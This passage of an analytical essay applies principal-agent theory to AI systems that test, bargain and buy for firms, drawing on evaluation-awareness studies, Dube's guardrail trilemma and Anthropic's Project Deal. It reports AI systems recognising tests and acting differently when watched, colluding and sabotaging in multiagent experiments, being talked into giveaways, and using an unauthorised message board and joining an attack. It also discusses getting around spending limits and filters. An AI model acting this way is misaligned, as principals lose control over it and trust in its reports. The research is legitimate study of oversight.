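It is easy to make present systems forget, but hard to make tests look real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. The models rated a test record as more test-like than a real one between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

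The models were asked directly, so these figures measure what they can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on unprompted recognition if the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's own systems encounter.

Other researchers have examined models' internal states instead of asking the models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that these states distinguish tests from real use, even though nobody trained the models to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for all six models it covers.

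Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a system does, and the evidence on whether it does is less settled. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert misbehaviour more common and adding awareness made it less common, though Hobbhahn cautions that questions about cause and effect remain. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a draft report, cites a contrasting study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added or removed sentences about being tested in the written reasoning of open models and found little effect on behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

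This evidence contradicts the assumption that systems can't tell tests from real tasks. It doesn't show whether the weaker condition holds, because an average score can't reveal whether some clues appear only in real use. A model that confuses most tests with real tasks could still identify a few real tasks with certainty, which is enough in the coding example.

The principal can make tests and real use harder to tell apart by changing either one. She can make her tests more realistic, for instance by taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the new system write its own. Li and colleagues found traces of the model that wrote the original in such conversations, even after replacing the last nine messages. She can also restrict the real tasks, as Kovařík and colleagues suggest, so that everything the system meets in use could also have appeared in a test. She then loses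 whatever the system could have done with the tasks she excludes.

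## AI systems that bargain and buy on someone's behalf

A firm that uses an AI system to buy its supplies can restrict the system's offers as well as test it beforehand. The head of the firm is then the principal, the AI system is the delegate and the supplier is the agent. Thereze and Vaidya's theorem describes what the principal can achieve by choosing which menus to permit. They don't discuss AI systems, so claims here about how well an AI buyer meets their conditions are inferences unless a source is named.

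### The theorem's conditions for an AI buyer

The theorem requires that an offer outside the rule has no force. Software can enforce a spending limit more strictly than the offices in Punjab could, because it can refuse a payment before any money moves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Google protocol that uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments by AI systems. A seller or a bank could presumably check each purchase against such a mandate.

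A limit on menus is harder to enforce. Software that checks only payments would miss an AI system that deletes the one-unit contract from its menu to push suppliers into selling two units. The firm could prevent this by storing the permitted menus itself and letting the system choose only which one to send. The supplier would then pick a contract on a form the system can't alter, which also meets the requirement that the supplier sees the menu and makes the final choice.

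AI systems can also bargain much more freely. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's Claude models haggled for its employees in ordinary language. A seller's system suggested about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's system offered $55, and they agreed on $65. The theorem doesn't cover such haggling, because each side can adjust its next offer to what it has just learned. A supplier that expects this has a reason to hide a low cost. The conversation may also include promises that a check on payments would miss, such as a larger order next month. Anthropic notes that the legal framework for such dealings doesn't exist yet, so it is unclear whether those promises would bind the firm.

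The theorem also assumes that the delegate's preferences are fixed, but conversation can change what an AI system tries to do. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* describes a vending kiosk that Claude ran in the Wall Street Journal's offices in late 2025, starting with $1,000. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists talked the system into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. A minimum price in the payment software would have prevented the giveaways, whatever the journalists said.

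A supplier could try the same on an AI buyer. In a version of the earlier price-cap example, the delegate's values and the supplier's costs run from $0 to $100, and each unit is worth half as much to the principal as to the delegate. The best cap is $16.67, which gives the principal an average gain of $1.85. If the supplier can always talk the system into offering the full $16.67, she still gains $1.39 on average. Without a cap, the system might offer $100 every time, and she would lose $75 on average. If she expected the supplier always to succeed, the best cap would be $12.50, for an average gain of $1.56. A restriction can therefore protect her even if the system's aims are unstable, as long as she can accept the worst offer it permits.

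A human delegate can refuse to take part, so the theorem includes a participation condition. The principal can probably drop that condition for an AI system, which has no business of its own to return to. But the system still needs information about the firm's outside option, or it may accept a deal that is worse for the firm than no deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI systems' behaviour in procurement bargaining with a theoretical equilibrium. The comparison distinguishes systems that create value from those that give it to the other side, or destroy it by delaying or accepting a bad deal. Software can block bad deals only if the firm can say what the goods are worth, and the firm may have wanted the system to make that judgement.

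Thereze and Vaidya set collusion aside because they assume that the principal can observe and regulate what the delegate and the agent agree. If the supplier also uses an AI system, the two systems might collude without any hidden refund by settling on the most generous permitted menu every time, perhaps without discussing it if they run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude systems. A firm can store every message its system sends, whereas it can't record what a buyer and a salesman say over lunch. But the record is complete only if the systems have no other way to communicate.

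### Telling the truth to an AI proxy

An AI buyer often learns what the firm needs from an employee, who may not describe the need honestly. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies this reporting step. A user reports a type, such as how much they value an item, and an AI proxy turns the report into a market action, such as a bid. The proof of the revelation principle uses a similar procedure, but an AI proxy may not choose the best action for its user.

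Let $\pi(t)$ be the proxy's action after a report of $t$, and let $U(m\mid\theta)$ be what a user of type $\theta$ expects from action $m$. The proxy's reach is the set of all actions that some report would produce. Dube defines the within-range regret as

$$W(\theta)=\max_{m\in\text{Reach}}U(m\mid\theta)-U(\pi(\theta)\mid\theta).$$

This is the gap between the best action the user could get from the proxy and the action the user gets by reporting honestly. The proxy is loyal over its range if the gap is zero for every type.

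Dube's first theorem states that the most a user can gain by misreporting is $W(\theta)$. This is because a report can only select one of the actions within reach. Honest reporting is therefore the user's best policy exactly when the proxy is loyal over its range.

Such a proxy may still be useless. One that always bids $10 gives its user no reason to lie, because lying doesn't change the bid. Loyalty also depends on the market. A proxy that bids exactly the reported value is loyal in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the winner pays their own bid, a user who values the item at $80 and says so can never make a profit, so they have a reason to report a lower value.

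### A spending limit and its costs

A guardrail, in Dube's model, is a rule that can only remove actions from the proxy's reach. It may have three properties:

- It is binding if an honest report does not lead to the action that would be best for the user without the guardrail.
- It is truthful if honesty is still the user's best policy.
- It is capability-preserving if some report still leads to that best action.

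Dube proves that no guardrail can have all three properties when the user has a single best action. If an honest report would not lead to that action but another report would, the user gains by misreporting.

Suppose an employee needs a good worth $80 to their division. The supplier's cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The firm's AI system offers the supplier half the value the employee reports, which is the best offer for that value. If the employee reports honestly, the system offers $40 and the supplier accepts 40 per cent of the time, so the division gains $16 on average. The firm then sets a limit, and the system lowers any higher offer to that limit.

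| Limit on the offer | Offer after an honest report | Division's average gain from honesty | Best average gain from any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 40% of the reported value | $32 | $15.36 | $16.00, by reporting $100 |
| $30 | $30 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 40% of the reported value, up to $36 | $32 | $15.36 | $15.84, by reporting $90 |

Dube uses the 40 per cent limit as an example for bids in an auction. That limit preserves capability but rewards the employee for exaggerating the value by a quarter. The $30 limit gives the employee no reason to exaggerate, but no report leads to the best offer. With the combined limit, the employee can recover $0.48 of the $0.64 loss by exaggerating, but the remaining $0.16 can't be recovered. Dube shows more generally that a guardrail's design determines how the loss divides between these two parts but can't eliminate it.

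The head of the firm may want the employee to lose some capability. If she thinks divisions spend too much, a fixed limit serves her better than a proportional one, which the employee can undo. The best cap on menus works the same way, because the delegate cannot get a menu above the cutoff, whatever it claims about the need. The trilemma is a greater problem when the limit is only meant to catch mistakes, because the limit then also blocks purchases the firm would want.

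The user's incentives also depend on whether the limit applies before or after the system chooses an offer. Suppose the firm permits only offers of $20 and $45. If the system chooses $40 and software rounds it down to $20, the division gains $12 on average. The employee would do better to report a value of $90, which leads to an offer of $45 and an average gain of $15.75. If the system instead chooses the better of the two permitted offers, it will offer $45 after an honest report. Dube proves that honesty is always optimal when a proxy picks the user's best option from a fixed permitted set.

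Dube applies the same reasoning to safety rules for language models. If a filter changes a model's answer but a different prompt would still produce the answer the user wants, the user has a reason to look for that prompt. Dube presents this as an interpretation of the theorem, which doesn't cover how hard the prompt would be to find.

A limit can also do harm by removing an option that no user would choose unless others did too. Suppose two firms' proxies each choose whether to join a shared delivery scheme. Each firm gains 4 if both join, 3 if it delivers alone, and nothing if it joins and the other doesn't. A ban on joining makes no difference if each proxy expects the other to deliver alone, since both would then deliver alone anyway. But the ban also prevents them from both joining, which cuts the best total gain from 8 to 6. Dube uses an example with these payoffs to show that protecting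 each user's best action does not always protect the users as a group.

### Testing limits on language models

In July 2026, Dube tested the theory on 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. There was one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 300. Dube told the models to maximise the client's expected surplus, but didn't tell them that software would reduce the part of any bid above 40 to two fifths of its size.

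If the item is worth 200 to the client, the best bid is 100. If the client reports that value honestly, a model that bids well chooses 100, but the software reduces the bid to 64. To end up with a bid of 100, the client would have to claim a value of about 380.

With every model, clients could gain on average by exaggerating the value they reported. Seventeen models always bid half of the reported value, up to 300. With these models, honest clients lost 5.79 on average, about 15 per cent of what they could have earned without the limit. A fixed maximum bid of 40 removed the reason to exaggerate, but it cost clients 16.2 on average.

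Testing 25 models may make the match with the theory look more impressive than it is, because the client's gain from exaggerating follows from arithmetic once a model bids half of the reported value. Dube also designed the limit for the experiment, so the results don't measure the effect of any company's safety rules.

Different ways of communicating a limit produced more varied results. Dube gave five of the models a list of four permitted bids, equal to a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reported value. Four models chose half, which was best for the client, while GPT-4o chose three quarters. When Dube gave the models the formula for the limit and asked them to allow for it, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so accurately or nearly so. The other three overcorrected, and their clients did worse than when the models knew nothing about the limit. In this small test,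 models handled a list of permitted bids better than a formula they had to apply themselves.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Instructions to an AI buyer are almost always incomplete, so the system has to fill the gaps.

In Project Deal, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to bargain. Each participant had a budget of $100. The AI systems then traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one. In that version, the systems made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

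One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. A price limit wouldn't have prevented this, because the price wasn't the problem. The theorem assumes that the delegate knows its own type, but an AI buyer has only the information about the need that its user has conveyed. So it may choose the wrong menu from the permitted list even if it acts entirely in the user's interest.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this gap. Employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading and had an AI system trade for them. Each also ranked ten books, and the system's ranking agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the systems lacked information about the participants, rather than because they traded badly.

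The instructions about bargaining style had little measurable effect in Project Deal. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, the effect of the aggressive instructions was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less either.

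Users may still influence the results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining varied substantially from one person to another. The findings are compatible if users influence a deal more through the prices and facts they supply than through the tone they ask for.

The choice of model mattered more. In two versions of Project Deal, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, or the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 was the fair midpoint.

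A principal therefore can't count on users to report that their system bargains badly. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap might be larger or smaller in a more competitive market. The experiment also compared prices and satisfaction, so it can't show how reliably a system keeps to a price limit under pressure. Dube's test can't show this either, because the software applied the limit after each model had chosen its bid.

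An AI system that always obeys a price limit can still make a bad purchase. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI systems representing customers dealt with AI systems representing businesses, including Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

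A system with this habit and a limit of $50 might pay $49 to the first seller when another would have charged $30. The firm could reduce the problem by having software collect several offers before showing the system any of them, much as Punjab's officers have to get three quotes. The habit could also cause trouble on the supplier's side, because the theorem relies on the agent picking its best contract from the menu, and a supplier's AI system might pick the first one it sees.

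### When a system can get around its limits

All of these limits work only if the system has no other way to act. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged*, the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 1,200 AI systems used an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 were involved in a later attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

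A spending limit written only in an AI buyer's instructions works only if the system is willing to obey it. The same is true of a limit in software that the system has permission to edit, unless it lacks the skill to do so. A bank that rejects payments above the limit offers better protection, but only if the system can't pay from another account.

A single gap can defeat a carefully designed list of menus. In the two-version example, an AI delegate that could pay from another account would order A for 4 every time, as if the principal had set no rule.
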